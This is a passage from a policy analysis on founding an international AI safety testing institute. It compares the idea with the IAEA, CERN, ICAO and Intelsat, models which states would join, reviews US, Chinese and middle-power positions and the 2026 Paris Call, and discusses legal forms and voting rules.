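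This arrangement keeps the most important countries involved, but others resent it. India, Israel and Pakistan can sit on the Board and judge NPT members, although they never joined the treaty themselves. Findlay advises the designers of an AI regime to avoid a permanent division into haves and have-nots.

Findlay also criticises the agency for having limited its contact with the nuclear industry from the beginning. That did less harm when governments owned the reactors. An AI body would deal with companies that know more about the technology than any of its members, so it would need some regular way to consult them. Findlay suggests looking at the International Labour Organization, where employers and trade unions are represented alongside governments.

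### Three objections to an "IAEA for AI"

Critics say that governments agreed in 1957 about the danger of nuclear weapons but do not agree about AI. Belfield replies that the main states do agree that frontier AI could threaten national security. Belfield admits that scientists are less sure about future models, but expects testing to supply the missing evidence.

The history of the Baruch Plan suggests that both sides put too much weight on agreement about danger. Nobody doubted in 1946 that atomic bombs were dangerous, but the plan failed because the Soviet Union thought the terms would leave it permanently behind. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that the NPT became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. The objection is therefore serious for a body with binding powers, and Belfield's reply does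 not fully answer it. A testing institute needs much less agreement, because its members only have to agree that the tests are worth paying for.

Training an AI model takes a huge, visible and expensive facility, as Belfield points out in response to another common objection, that software is intangible. Belfield accepts the objection for a finished model. On the trends Belfield cites, the largest training run in 2030 could use five gigawatts of electricity and tens of millions of chips. The supply chain for AI chips is also narrow. Many steps in making them have between one and three manufacturers, compared with between 6 and 59 for each of the goods on the main nuclear export-control list.

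This reply depends entirely on being able to track computing hardware and on frontier models continuing to need a great deal of it. Belfield acknowledges that the case would be much weaker if better algorithms or training spread over many sites removed the need for giant data centres. Baker, in another study that Hatz covers, thinks verification could be manageable if governments concentrate on chips and prepare the methods early. Hatz also reports two limits that Sastry and colleagues found in the comparison with uranium. Chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and once a developer publishes a model's weights, controlling the chips used to train it no longer contains the model.

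*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that AI capabilities have no equivalent of the nuclear material that IAEA safeguards measure, so an AI agency modelled on the IAEA would copy the institution without the knowledge it depends on. Tracking chips would not solve this. It could show an inspector how much computing a company used, but that is only a rough guide to what the resulting model can do.

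How far the IAEA comparison applies depends on the body's mandate. A body that has to find secret training runs needs hardware it can track. The example institute doesn't look for secret training runs, and after release it benefits from a model being a file, because testers can run a downloaded copy as often as they like. The institute does face the measurement problem, because it has to decide what counts as a dangerous result, and the IAEA's experience offers little help with that.

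Some critics also say that the IAEA failed. Belfield answers that most assessments consider it remarkably successful at agreeing safeguards, promoting nuclear energy and detecting violations. This reply doesn't rely on any assumption about chips, but it does depend on the NPT, without which most countries would have had no duty to accept inspections. Belfield's substitute is a treaty under which only countries that comply with the AI agency's rules could import advanced chips. That again assumes governments can track the chips. It also relies on export controls, which the example institute's founders have already excluded from its mandate. The argument about the IAEA's record is mostly irrelevant to them because it concerns hidden programmes and enforcement.

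### What the nuclear analogy is good for

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Most acknowledge that AI differs from nuclear technology in that it has uses throughout the economy, private companies lead it, and it changes much faster. Hatz argues that the comparison can still be valuable in three ways that don't require the technologies to be closely alike. It provides concepts, such as deterrence, for describing rivalry between states. It helps people avoid approaches that are unlikely to work. It also makes ambitious ideas easier to discuss, since serious people once considered putting all dangerous nuclear work under international control.

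The warnings are the most useful part for a feasibility assessment. A concept can help describe a problem without showing that any institution could solve it. The ambitious ideas need particular care. Governments once discussed international control for several years but did not adopt it, so this history shows only that they were willing to consider it.

Hatz also noticed that researchers have shifted their comparisons from the 1940s, when scientists first understood what a bomb could do, to the later period of treaties and inspections. An assessor should therefore say which year of nuclear history the comparison uses. For an institute that has not opened yet, the IAEA in 1957, when it was founded, is a better guide than the IAEA in 2026.

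### Four other comparators

Governments set up the IPCC in 1988 to review climate research. It has a secretariat of 14, and scientists from around the world write its reports. Governments approve the outline and nominate most of the authors. Other scientists review the first draft, governments review the second, and government delegates then approve the summary for policymakers sentence by sentence. This is slow, but it gives the findings unusual authority because governments have accepted the wording. The first report, in 1990, helped bring about the UN climate convention two years later.

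The example institute should not copy this process. The main IPCC reports come out every five to seven years, but a test report on an AI model may be out of date within months. The IPCC also avoids blaming particular countries or companies, partly because that would cause trouble with its members, while the institute's main product is a report on a named company's model. If member governments had to approve each sentence, the company and its home government would put pressure on them over every report.

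CERN is closer in form to a multinational AI safety body. Twelve European governments founded it in 1954 because none of them could afford the machines that American physicists were getting. It now serves more than 13,000 visiting physicists. Its founding convention bars its head from taking instructions from any government. CERN is strong evidence that a dozen medium-sized countries can pool money for scientific work over many decades.

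The comparison with CERN fails on access, because CERN owns its accelerators, while an AI safety laboratory would depend on commercial developers for the most capable models. Chatham House warns that such a laboratory could fall behind and that good researchers might then not want to work there. However, an AI body could start much faster, because buying computers is easier than building a particle accelerator. Christopher Llewellyn Smith, the physicist who wrote the CERN chapter in the Microsoft volume, suggests attaching an AI organisation to an existing one, which is a point in favour of the hosted unit.

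ICAO sets safety standards for international flights, and its method for writing them could suit AI. Governments choose the subject, and panels of technical experts, who represent no country, draft the text. ICAO's council then adopts it, and it takes effect unless a majority of member states object. A country that cannot comply may formally report how its rules differ from the standard, but it has reason to comply eventually because other countries may stop approving its airlines.

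ICAO's audits of member states would be harder to imitate. ICAO cannot ground an aircraft or punish an airline, so its audits matter because regulators in large markets act on safety failures. When the US regulator found in 2021 that Mexico fell short of ICAO standards, it stopped Mexican airlines from adding new services to the United States until September 2023. The example institute could let outside experts draft its test methods, as ICAO does, but developers would lose little by ignoring the results unless members' regulators or customers acted on them.

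Intelsat is the least known of the four and the most interesting for anyone hoping to involve the United States. In the early 1960s the Americans had the money and technology to build a global satellite network alone, but they chose to share it. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the Americans wanted a success against the Soviet Union, influence in developing countries, and to keep the telephone company AT&T from having a monopoly. They also needed other countries to accept ground stations and reserve radio frequencies.

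The negotiators set up Intelsat quickly. Congress passed the founding law in August 1962, and the United States signed interim agreements with its allies two years later. These left the Americans in charge but required allied support for important decisions and provided for a later renegotiation. The final agreements, in 1973, ended the American majority and began to move management to Intelsat itself. By then its satellites had covered the world for four years. The members privatised it in 2001, after competitors had appeared and the Cold War had ended.

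Forethought offers Intelsat as a model for building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the best humans at nearly all economically useful mental work. Its later paper, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, still prefers this model to the alternatives. Forethought accepts that AGI would matter far more to armies than satellites did, and that governments did much of the early satellite research while companies lead in AI. It also notes that the United States depends on allies for AI, above all on the chipmaker TSMC in Taiwan and the equipment maker ASML in the Netherlands, which gives some allies bargaining power.

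But the arrangement began with a leading state that wanted partners. In 2026 the American government refuses to cede authority over AI to international bodies, and the example institute has no technology leader among its members. The institute's founders can still use the idea of an interim agreement. Twelve governments could start work under temporary terms and settle the permanent ones after a few years of results.

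| Comparator | What it supports for the example institute | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA | A narrow start with room to grow; saying publicly when lack of access prevents a conclusion | Rights of inspection, or the expectation that the United States and China would grant them |
| IPCC | Careful outside review of the institute's methods | Government approval of individual test reports |
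| CERN | Twelve states paying for shared staff and equipment over decades; attaching a new body to an existing one | Access to models that companies own |
| ICAO | Independent experts drafting technical methods for a council to adopt | Influence over developers without action by regulators or large markets |
| Intelsat | A quick interim agreement among a few states, with a fixed promise to renegotiate | American participation, unless Washington wants something from the members |
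| Baruch Plan | Checking early whether outsiders will see the terms as unfair | The belief that agreement about a danger is enough to found a body |

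## Find out which states would join and stay

Organisers should find out which states would join before they draft a treaty, because voting, fees and staffing all depend on the membership. A treaty written for 40 countries would be of little use if only 12 joined.

States often stay out of bodies they support because the benefits reach them anyway. For example, a government may want an institute to succeed but still free-ride by reading its published test results without helping to pay for them.

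### How many members an agreement can hold

No world government can make a country join a treaty or stop it from leaving. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett asked which agreements could survive under those conditions. An agreement is self-enforcing if no member would do better by leaving and no outsider would do better by joining.

In a simple version of the model, each participant bears a cost c and gives every state, itself included, a benefit b. If b is smaller than c, no state will act alone. When k states act together, each receives k·b and bears c, so participation is worthwhile only if k·b is at least c.

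Suppose b = 1 and c = 3.5. If three states joined, each would receive 3 and pay 3.5, so they would give up. If four joined, each would receive 4, a net gain of 0.5.

| Participants | Net gain of each | What one would get by leaving | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.5 | 0 | Nobody takes part |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0, because the other three would stop | The agreement holds |
| 5 | 1.5 | 4, because the other four would carry on | One leaves |
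| 12 | 8.5 | 11, because the other eleven would carry on | Members leave until four remain |

A larger coalition is better for everyone, but it also increases the benefits a member could still enjoy without contributing if it left. The number of eligible states does not affect k, which is 4 whether 12 or 190 states could join. However, four participants achieve a smaller share of the possible gain when more states are eligible. With 12 eligible states, the combined net gain is 34 with four participants, compared with 102 if all 12 took part. With 190, four participants would achieve only about 2% of the possible gain.

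In the model, a large agreement lasts only when there is little to gain from it. If c were 11.5, participants would benefit only if all 12 states joined. All 12 would stay, but each would be only 0.5 better off.

These results depend on strong assumptions. The states are identical, each takes part fully or not at all, and every extra participant adds the same benefit. They cannot pay or punish one another, and they cannot keep the benefits from outsiders. The remaining three must also stop cooperating when the fourth leaves. If they would carry on out of habit or embarrassment, even a coalition of four is unstable. Real governments, however, deal with each other constantly on other matters, and a free-rider may lose out in those dealings.

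The example institute's members are not identical, but similar reasoning applies to them. Suppose the institute's work is worth twice its cost to the 12 members together, and each benefits in proportion to its national income. Any group with more than half of the combined income would then gain even if it paid the whole cost. The largest member and two of the next three have 55%, so those three governments could fund the institute while the other nine benefited without paying. If the work were worth only 1.2 times its cost, the group would need 83% of the income, which takes at least eight members. A stronger case for the institute can therefore give each government more reason to leave the funding to others, because a smaller group would gain from paying for it alone.

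### Keeping some benefits for members

One remedy is to give members a benefit that outsiders cannot have. Economists call such a benefit a club good if one member's use does not reduce what is left for the others. Blomquist and colleagues give satellite networks and academic journals as examples.

States have much more reason to join and stay in a club. Suppose a service costs 12 units however many members use it, and is worth 2 units to each. With four members, each would pay 3 and lose 1. With six, each would break even. With twelve, each would pay 1 and receive 2, and a member that left would save 1 but give up 2. Each member's share of the cost falls as others join, so existing members want newcomers and have no reason to leave.

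The example institute can limit only some of its benefits to members, because its mandate is to publish its methods and most of its results. It can reserve four things: findings that would help an attacker, early briefings, training for national officials, and a say in what the institute tests. Before drafting starts, the founders could ask each government how much it would pay for those benefits alone. A government that would pay nothing for them will be hard to keep as a member when its budget is tight.

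More secrecy would strengthen the club, but it has drawbacks. If the institute found a dangerous flaw and told only 12 governments, criminals could still exploit the flaw in other countries and attack members from there. Secrets also become harder to keep as membership grows.

Trade rules are another remedy. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, made staying out expensive by restricting trade in the harmful chemicals with countries outside it. According to allAfrica, President Macron of France proposed something similar for AI in November 2026, arguing that companies should have to accept agreed safety principles before they could sell in a market. That could work for a large market such as the EU, but twelve middle powers would first have to be sure that developers would rather comply than leave.

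### Testing and restraint need different members

The number of members a body needs also depends on how their efforts combine. The model above adds them up, which suits a problem like pollution, where every tonne counts equally. Testing a released AI model is closer to what economists call a best-effort problem, because if five teams study the same model and publish their findings, the world learns roughly what the most capable team learned. Restraint by developers is a weakest-link problem, because the public is exposed to a dangerous kind of model if even one of five companies releases it.

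A body that tests AI systems needs only a few states willing to pay for one very good team. Those states can do the work without the agreement of the rest, though they may resent paying for it. If the body is meant to restrain development, every country with a developer near the frontier has to take part. A country that refuses saves money, and its companies may also gain customers or a military lead while their rivals hold back. Blomquist and colleagues similarly argue that when great powers provide safety on their own terms, their uncoordinated decisions may still intensify the race.

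Testing before release falls somewhere between the two. Skill matters, but even the best team can't test an unreleased model unless its developer grants access. An institute with access to four of the five leading developers can warn its members about unreleased models from those four, but not from the fifth.

### A procedure for assessing participation

An assessor can do most of this work from public information and private conversations with officials.

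1. For each function in the mandate, list the states without which it fails. A good way to find them is to remove one state at a time and ask what the body could still deliver. Companies belong on the list if the work depends on their consent.
2. For each one, write down what it would gain by joining, what it would cost, and what it would do instead. The alternative is the easiest to forget, and it often decides the matter.
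3. Look for commitments of money or access.
4. Ask what would make the state leave later, such as an election, a higher fee or a threat from an ally.

Here are the first two steps for the example institute.

| Party (illustration) | Gain | Cost | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest member | A stronger team than it would fund alone | The largest fee, and some of its own experts | Build its own institute |
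| Next three members | Independent advice on models they cannot examine well themselves | A substantial fee | Form a smaller group, or work with the British institute |
| Other eight members | Skills that they could not afford separately | A small fee | Read the published results for nothing |
| United States, as an outsider | Little, since it has its own testers | Foreigners examine its companies' products | Keep its own agreements with developers |
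| A leading developer | One set of tests for 12 governments | Staff time, and the risk of leaks or bad publicity | Work only with the American and British institutes |

The institute could test released models without any one of its small members. It could hardly do so if all four large members were missing, because the other eight have only 30% of the income. No outside state has to join, but early testing needs American developers to cooperate and their government not to forbid it.

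Evidence of commitment is easy to overrate. When 135 leaders mention AI at the General Assembly, each has given it only a few sentences of a speech. A signature on a declaration is slightly stronger evidence, because journalists may quote it later. A government shows more commitment when it budgets money for next year or sends three of its best testers to work on a pilot project, because it has given up something it wanted for other purposes. The equivalent for a developer is a signed agreement that sets dates, names the models and describes the access.

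### The United States and China

At an AI summit in India in February 2026, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios stated the American position: "We totally reject global governance of AI." He added that AI governance must be local (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). The administration regards an international body as an obstacle to innovation, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. It prefers national, mostly voluntary governance. In September, President Trump brought together leading executives, who signed an agreement that relied mainly on self-regulation (The Brussels Times, *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*, 2026).

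The United States does join groups that it leads. In November it signed the San Francisco Declaration, on the unauthorised transfer and misuse of AI technology, with nine other countries, including the UK, Japan, India and Australia (Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). It also runs Pax Silica, an AI supply chain initiative that had 24 signatories by September, and remains in the network of national institutes, which requires little of its members. So the American objection is to bodies that might have authority over American companies.

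A bigger worry for the example institute is that the United States might discourage others from joining. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) describes a draft State Department letter that Reuters reported in August. In it, the department would tell 35 countries that they cannot combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The likely target was China's new organisation, but the draft did not name China, so the phrase could also cover a group of middle powers. Reuters could not establish whether or when the department would send the letter.

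Brookings thinks Washington might also put pressure on a middle-power group through licences for advanced chips, conditions in cloud contracts or security relationships. It was writing about a far more ambitious plan to build industrial AI, and a small testing institute would be less provocative. Still, the founders should ask each prospective member whether it would stay if Washington objected. Brookings also observes that the American industry depends in turn on memory chips from South Korea and chipmaking equipment from Europe and Japan.

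China, by contrast, has consistently supported inclusive international bodies that work by consensus, according to CSIS. But it sponsors its own, the World AI Cooperation Organization, whose rules are covered under legal form. Nothing in China's conduct in 2026 suggests that it would let a foreign institute test unreleased Chinese models, and it has little reason to join a body in which American allies would hold most of the votes. The institute can test many Chinese models without permission, because their developers publish the weights.

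A state's signature can be weak evidence of its commitment. Kazakhstan joined the Chinese organisation and signed the American-led Pax Silica in the same year, and its president also signed the September call for controls on frontier AI. It is sensible for a country in Kazakhstan's position to stay on good terms with everyone, so an assessor can't tell from these signatures whether it is committed to any of the three.

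### The middle powers

In April 2026 Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, expressed interest in working with countries of similar size on AI security and named France, Germany and Canada as partners, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Other governments had become interested in AISI's work after AISI showed that Anthropic's Claude Mythos model could exploit security weaknesses. Kendall said this cooperation should not be seen as weakening Britain's relationship with the United States.

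The UK has much to offer a joint institute but less to gain from one, because it already has a respected team and agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. It might fear that sharing them would put them at risk, so it is more likely to join an institute than to found one. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes to broker a larger, global agreement during Britain's G20 presidency.

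Canada looks like a better prospect, though not a certain one. In a speech at Davos early in 2026, its prime minister, Mark Carney, urged middle powers to work together. In June, experts and officials met in Ottawa to discuss the latest International AI Safety Report, a review by more than 100 experts, and also talked about a middle-power coalition. One adviser complained that little had followed Carney's speech (BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*). The adviser also thought "nothing would happen" if Carney called for a pause in AI development, which was an argument for building a coalition first. That week Carney reportedly agreed that the United States could lead an AI coalition. Canada may want a middle-power group mainly as insurance against poor relations with Washington, in which case its interest would fade if those relations improved.

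The September call for control of frontier AI models is the widest expression of middle-power interest. Norway and Finland led it, and leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission had signed it by 21 September (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Its third request is only that UN members "explore creating" an institution, which a government could do by holding discussions, without committing to join.

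### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 Macron hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which the Dutch government published as the Paris Declaration. Six countries signed it that day: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies also signed that day, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026).

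The American treasury secretary took part in the discussions, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta (Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). A day later, the Dutch government's list of countries also included Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK. By 23 November, Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders.

The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models, a public repository of test methods and results, and faster warnings about serious incidents. The Call has no budget or deadlines, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it lacks enforcement power.

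For a testing institute, the most important part of the Call is the sentence on outside evaluation. Developers agree to support such evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements. OpenAI and Anthropic already work with the American and British institutes, so both could keep this commitment without giving a new institute any access. But the founders can quote the commitment when they ask for access, and a company that signed publicly may find it embarrassing to refuse. Google and Meta have made no such commitment in the Call, so the institute would have to persuade them separately.

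The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version list transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification as urgent matters, but the Canadian text omits verification. Ottawa may have posted an earlier draft. Still, an assessor should ask Canadian officials whether they accept verification, because it is the item that would need a body with powers.

Comparing lists of signatories is more useful than counting names. Six countries signed in Paris on the first day, and all but France had also been among the first signatories in September. The other five, Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway, are therefore reasonable first candidates for founding members. Signing required little of them either time, so the next step is to ask them for money.

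### The Secretary-General's call

On 23 November, Guterres appealed to every UN member to begin discussing a framework that would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models, allAfrica reported. The framework would also help every country put these into practice.

His one-year deadline leaves enough time to agree on principles, but very little to negotiate a treaty that sets up an organisation. The appeal also didn't list any states willing to pay. The subject will probably stay on the agenda, but the appeal is weak evidence that any particular country would join a new body.

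It does help fill in the gain column for poorer countries. At the same summit, in Barbados, participants asked for shared regional pools of computing power, according to Xinhua, and Guterres pointed to evidence that AI models perform worse, and can be less safe, in many African languages and Caribbean creoles. More than 40 governments had taken part in early consultations on the UN Dialogue. They too wanted practical results and help with development, according to the United Nations Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026), and there were strong warnings against duplicating existing forums. An institute that tested models in its members' own languages would offer such countries something that the American and British institutes have less reason to provide.

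### Start small or wait for both great powers

People who would wait for the United States and China to join have a good argument about restraint. They host nearly all the leading developers, and a dozen other countries cannot prevent a dangerous release by agreeing among themselves. A small body might also make a larger one harder to create, because its members would write rules without the great powers, which might then object to joining on someone else's terms. If the results were public, the United States and China would benefit without paying, much like the outsiders in Barrett's model. The institute would also use up scarce experts and might annoy the United States.

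Those who would start now can answer that neither power shows any sign of joining, and that waiting gives a veto to two governments that have already made other plans. A working institute would produce tests, trained staff and a record that sceptical governments could judge. Some people inside American companies may also want one. According to BetaKit, a speaker in Ottawa had recently met people working on frontier models at those companies who wanted middle powers "to step up to the plate", though this account is second-hand and anonymous.

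The case for starting with a few states is convincing for testing, because one good team is useful whoever funds it. It is much weaker for limits on what developers may build, which need both great powers. A treaty could be written to bind nobody until both have ratified it, but the nuclear test-ban treaty has a similar clause and has still not entered into force. Governments that want both testing and limits should therefore put them in separate agreements, so that testing can start before limits are agreed.

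The example institute can start with its 12 members and leave room for others. Its founders should first ask the four largest governments for a budget line, then ask several developers for written access agreements. They should also ask the US government, privately, whether it would let American companies share unreleased models with a foreign institute. In June 2026 an American export-control order required Anthropic to keep foreigners from using two of its models, and the company had to suspend them for everyone until the government lifted the controls, according to Brookings. If the US government would not allow sharing, the institute could still open, but its founders should promise their parliaments only tests of released models.

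## Choose the legal form, membership and voting rules

Once the organisers know which governments are likely to join, they can negotiate a founding text. It must specify what kind of legal body the members are creating, who may join later, and how members decide when they disagree. Lawyers write these clauses, but anyone who knows basic arithmetic can check them, and doing so sometimes reveals results that the drafters cannot have wanted.

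### Four legal forms

The lightest form is a memorandum of understanding, a written agreement between governments or agencies that is not legally binding. The network of national AI institutes works much like this. A unit inside an existing organisation uses that organisation's legal identity. An EU joint undertaking is a research partnership that the European Union can set up under Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU). A treaty organisation is a legal person in its own right and can sign contracts, hire staff and own property.

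| Form | Speed | Immunity | Holding money | Leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorandum | Months | None of its own | One member's agency has to hold it | At any time |
| Hosted unit | Months, if the host's members agree | The host's | Through the host's accounts | Donors stop paying, or the host closes the unit |
| EU joint undertaking | Needs a Commission proposal and a vote by EU governments | That of an EU body | Its own budget, under EU rules | On the terms of the EU regulation that creates it |
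| Treaty organisation | Usually years | Its own, in member countries | Its own accounts | Formal notice, often of a year |

Immunity from lawsuits matters more to a testing institute than to most new bodies, because the institute would publish unwelcome findings about rich companies. International organisations usually have this immunity in their members' courts for their official work. If the institute lacked it, a developer could ask a judge in the host country to block a report or order the release of the files behind it. A national agency working under a memorandum has only the protection its own country's law provides.

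Developers may object to immunity because they might have no court in which to claim damages if the institute leaked one of their unreleased models. The founders should therefore offer another remedy, such as binding arbitration, or developers will have one more reason to refuse access.

Immunity also applies only in member countries. The institute's testers would have none in California, where several leading developers have their head offices, unless the American government granted it. Governments planning an Advisory Centre to help poorer countries in disputes with foreign investors faced the same problem. A 2026 paper from the UN's trade law commission (UNCITRAL), *Summary of the third meeting on the operationalization of the Advisory Centre*, suggests a standard agreement that non-member countries could sign to give the Centre's staff similar protection.

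The think tank CFG's *Building CERN for AI*, a blueprint for a European AI laboratory, recommends the joint undertaking. A legal comparison that CFG commissioned from The Good Lobby, a non-profit, found this form a natural fit. CFG thinks it combines the accountability of an EU institution with room to act like a start-up. The laboratory would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years, making it a far bigger project than a testing institute.

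A joint undertaking suits a group of mostly EU countries. Article 187 covers structures for carrying out EU research programmes, so a laboratory that develops test methods could probably qualify, while an inspectorate would be harder to justify. But the EU's institutions would create the body and set its terms, which Canada or Japan might object to if they were paying a large part of the bill.

Ratifying a treaty can be slow. The EU ratified the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights on 15 May 2026, 20 months after it opened for signature on 5 September 2024, according to Verdragenbank's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the Dutch treaty database. China took less than four months to ratify the agreement that creates its World AI Cooperation Organization, but it had proposed the organisation and will host it, so it had a strong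 motive to hurry. The example institute's founders should look for at least one government that wants the treaty enough to find early parliamentary time for it.

### Who may join

Membership of the World AI Cooperation Organization is about as open as a treaty can make it. Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, reviewed the agreement article by article and found no entry criteria. Any state may apply, and the organisation's Council approves the application.

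Open membership has helped the World AI Cooperation Organization grow. The 29 countries that signed on 16 July 2026 included Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba, as well as ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Eight more signed at the end of July, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania (Qianlong's *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026)). By 9 November, China's foreign ministry counted 38 founding members (Cao and Sun, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026)). The organization also attracts countries such as Kazakhstan, which needs technology from both superpowers and wants a say in the rules, according to RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*.

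Letting any state join works for a body that offers training and advice. It is a poor fit for one that handles unreleased models, because a developer has to consider every state that might join. A developer that trusts 12 governments may not trust a thirteenth it has never dealt with.

Conditional membership reduces the problem if outsiders can check the conditions. "Shares our values" is a bad condition because the existing members can make it mean whatever they like. Better conditions would be a law that makes leaking the institute's files a crime, or an independent review of how the applicant's officials store secrets. The founders could also promise developers several months' notice before a new member sees anything confidential, so a company can withdraw a model if it objects.

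Tiered membership gives different countries different rights. CFG's laboratory would begin with EU countries, other European Economic Area countries and research partners such as the UK, Switzerland and Canada. More countries could join later in tiers, which would protect sensitive technology as membership grew. In the example institute, associate members might pay a small fee, attend the council without a vote and receive training, but would not see findings that could help an attacker.

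Associates may come to feel like second-class members, as some countries do at the IAEA. A published route to full membership would help. It should set the same conditions for associates that every full member, including the founders, has to meet.

If the body will have EU countries as members, its drafters also have to decide whether the EU itself may join. Schouten, Balasubramaniam and Love (2024) found in *Voting rights in treaties* that agreements typically give each state one vote, and that the most significant exceptions concern regional economic organisations. At the December 2025 meeting on the Advisory Centre, one objection was that such an organisation would vote in addition to its own member states. A common solution is to let the EU cast its members' votes for them, but give it no additional vote.

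### Seats for companies and experts

Besides giving technical advice, outsiders may make an organisation look more legitimate. The political scientists Panke, Polat and Hohlstein surveyed people who work at international organisations. According to Forethought's summary, respondents saw more legitimacy where non-governmental groups had access. The survey measured insiders' opinions, not whether access improved any decision.

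Giving companies votes in a testing institute would be a mistake. A developer with a vote on test methods could help choose the test that its own model will take, and might vote for tests that its competitors find difficult. The founders can still offer developers a standing committee, early access to draft methods and a fixed period to correct factual errors in a report without giving them a vote.

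Independent experts are easier to include. CFG would leave final control with a board of member countries and add two expert boards, one to check that the work keeps to the mission and the other to advise on scaling up and deploying systems. The draft rules for the Advisory Centre provide for an executive committee of five to ten people who serve in a personal capacity, though groups of governments may nominate them. In contrast, the World AI Cooperation Organization has only two organs, a Council and a Secretariat, although the Council may create others.

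In the example institute, a board of experts could write the test methods, the head could decide when to publish a report, and the council of member states could control the budget, appointments and admissions. Governments would then never vote on whether a particular company's model had done badly, so developers would have less reason to lobby them.

### Slow decisions or being outvoted

Each of the three main voting rules favours some members. Unanimity lets any member block a decision. Majority voting gives each member one vote, and the larger side wins. Weighted voting favours members that are richer or pay more.

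Forethought's overview draws on the legal scholars Posner and Sykes to describe a trade-off in voting rules. The more states that must agree, the longer decisions take, but the fewer states can be outvoted. Unanimity therefore makes it easy to persuade states to join, but hard for the body to act afterwards. Majority voting is quick, but governments that expect to lose votes may not join. Weighted voting attracts powerful states but worries small ones.

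The political scientists Blake and Payton collected data on about 300 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1944 and 2005. According to Forethought's summary, about 45% used majority voting, 35% unanimity and 20% weighted voting. Smaller organisations and those concerned with security were more likely to choose unanimity. These figures omit a lot of detail, since many organisations use one rule for routine business and a stricter one for money or amendments.

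The example institute is small and partly concerned with security, so if its founders followed past practice they would choose unanimity. But the data record only which rules governments agreed to, and governments like rules that protect them. Staff and officials surveyed by Panke and colleagues, however, thought that organisations solved problems less well when they had to decide by consensus, and better when the secretariat had some autonomy.

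The international technical unions of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries offer a precedent for majority voting, as they were among the first bodies to abandon unanimity. According to Zamora, a legal scholar whose 1980 history Forethought relies on, their authority was narrow, and the experts who ran them accepted being outvoted more readily than diplomats did. A testing institute has a similarly narrow job. Zamora also observed, surprisingly, that organisations with weighted voting operated with the most consensus. He attributed this to clear functions, objective criteria and competent secretariats, all of which a testing institute could have, though the claim is old and deserves only limited weight.

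CERN uses majority voting with equal votes, even though Germany pays far more than its smaller members. The votes are mostly about how to run shared equipment, so a government that is outvoted usually loses little.

ITER, the international fusion energy project, weights votes by contributions. The EU has about 45% of the votes, and no other member has more than about 10%. Yet the budget, the choice of head, new members and changes to cost sharing all require unanimity. On those decisions India has as much power as the EU, and the weights matter only for less important ones. A government offered weighted votes should therefore first ask which decisions the weights don't cover.

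The International Seabed Authority shows how complicated voting rules can get. Governments created it to prevent conflict over deep-sea mining before such mining became possible. Its Council contains four blocs of states with different interests, and according to Forethought, a major decision needs two thirds of the votes and a majority in each bloc. Distributing the benefits of mining requires unanimity. The United States never joined, and Forethought tentatively attributes this to the other members' refusal to accept weighted voting. If that is right, the protections that satisfied states already willing to join were not enough to persuade the strongest one.

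Middle powers can accept small shares of a weighted vote. In the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which includes China but not the United States, the UK has about 3% of the votes and the Netherlands about 1%. Banks may be a special case, however, because their members contribute capital and expect votes in proportion. Members of the example institute would also pay, but they would not receive shares in return.

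### Checking the World AI Cooperation Organization's rules

The World AI Cooperation Organization is a good example to practise on because its rules are short. It is an independent intergovernmental organisation based in Shanghai, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). The full agreement is hard to find online, so outsiders must rely on Magliveras's account of its articles.

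The organisation works only on civilian AI. Its functions include training, aligning technical standards, encouraging open-source development, and matching members that need AI services with members that supply them. Magliveras does not list model testing among its functions, so the example institute would not duplicate the organisation's work.

The Council can meet only if two thirds of all members attend. It first tries to reach consensus. If every effort fails, a decision needs two thirds of the members "present and voting".

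If the original 29 signatories were the members, any 14 of them could carry a decision. The quorum is two thirds of the members, which rounds up from 19.3 to 20, and a decision needs two thirds of those 20 votes, which rounds up from 13.3 to 14. Magliveras calculated 13, which is slightly too low, but he was right to worry that so few members could decide.

| Members | Quorum | Votes needed if only a quorum attends and all vote | Share of all members |
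|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 67% |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 48% |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 47% |

So a rule that appears to require two thirds can let fewer than half the members decide, because the second fraction applies to the first, and two thirds of two thirds is four ninths, or 44%. Rounding up to whole numbers makes the real figures a little higher.

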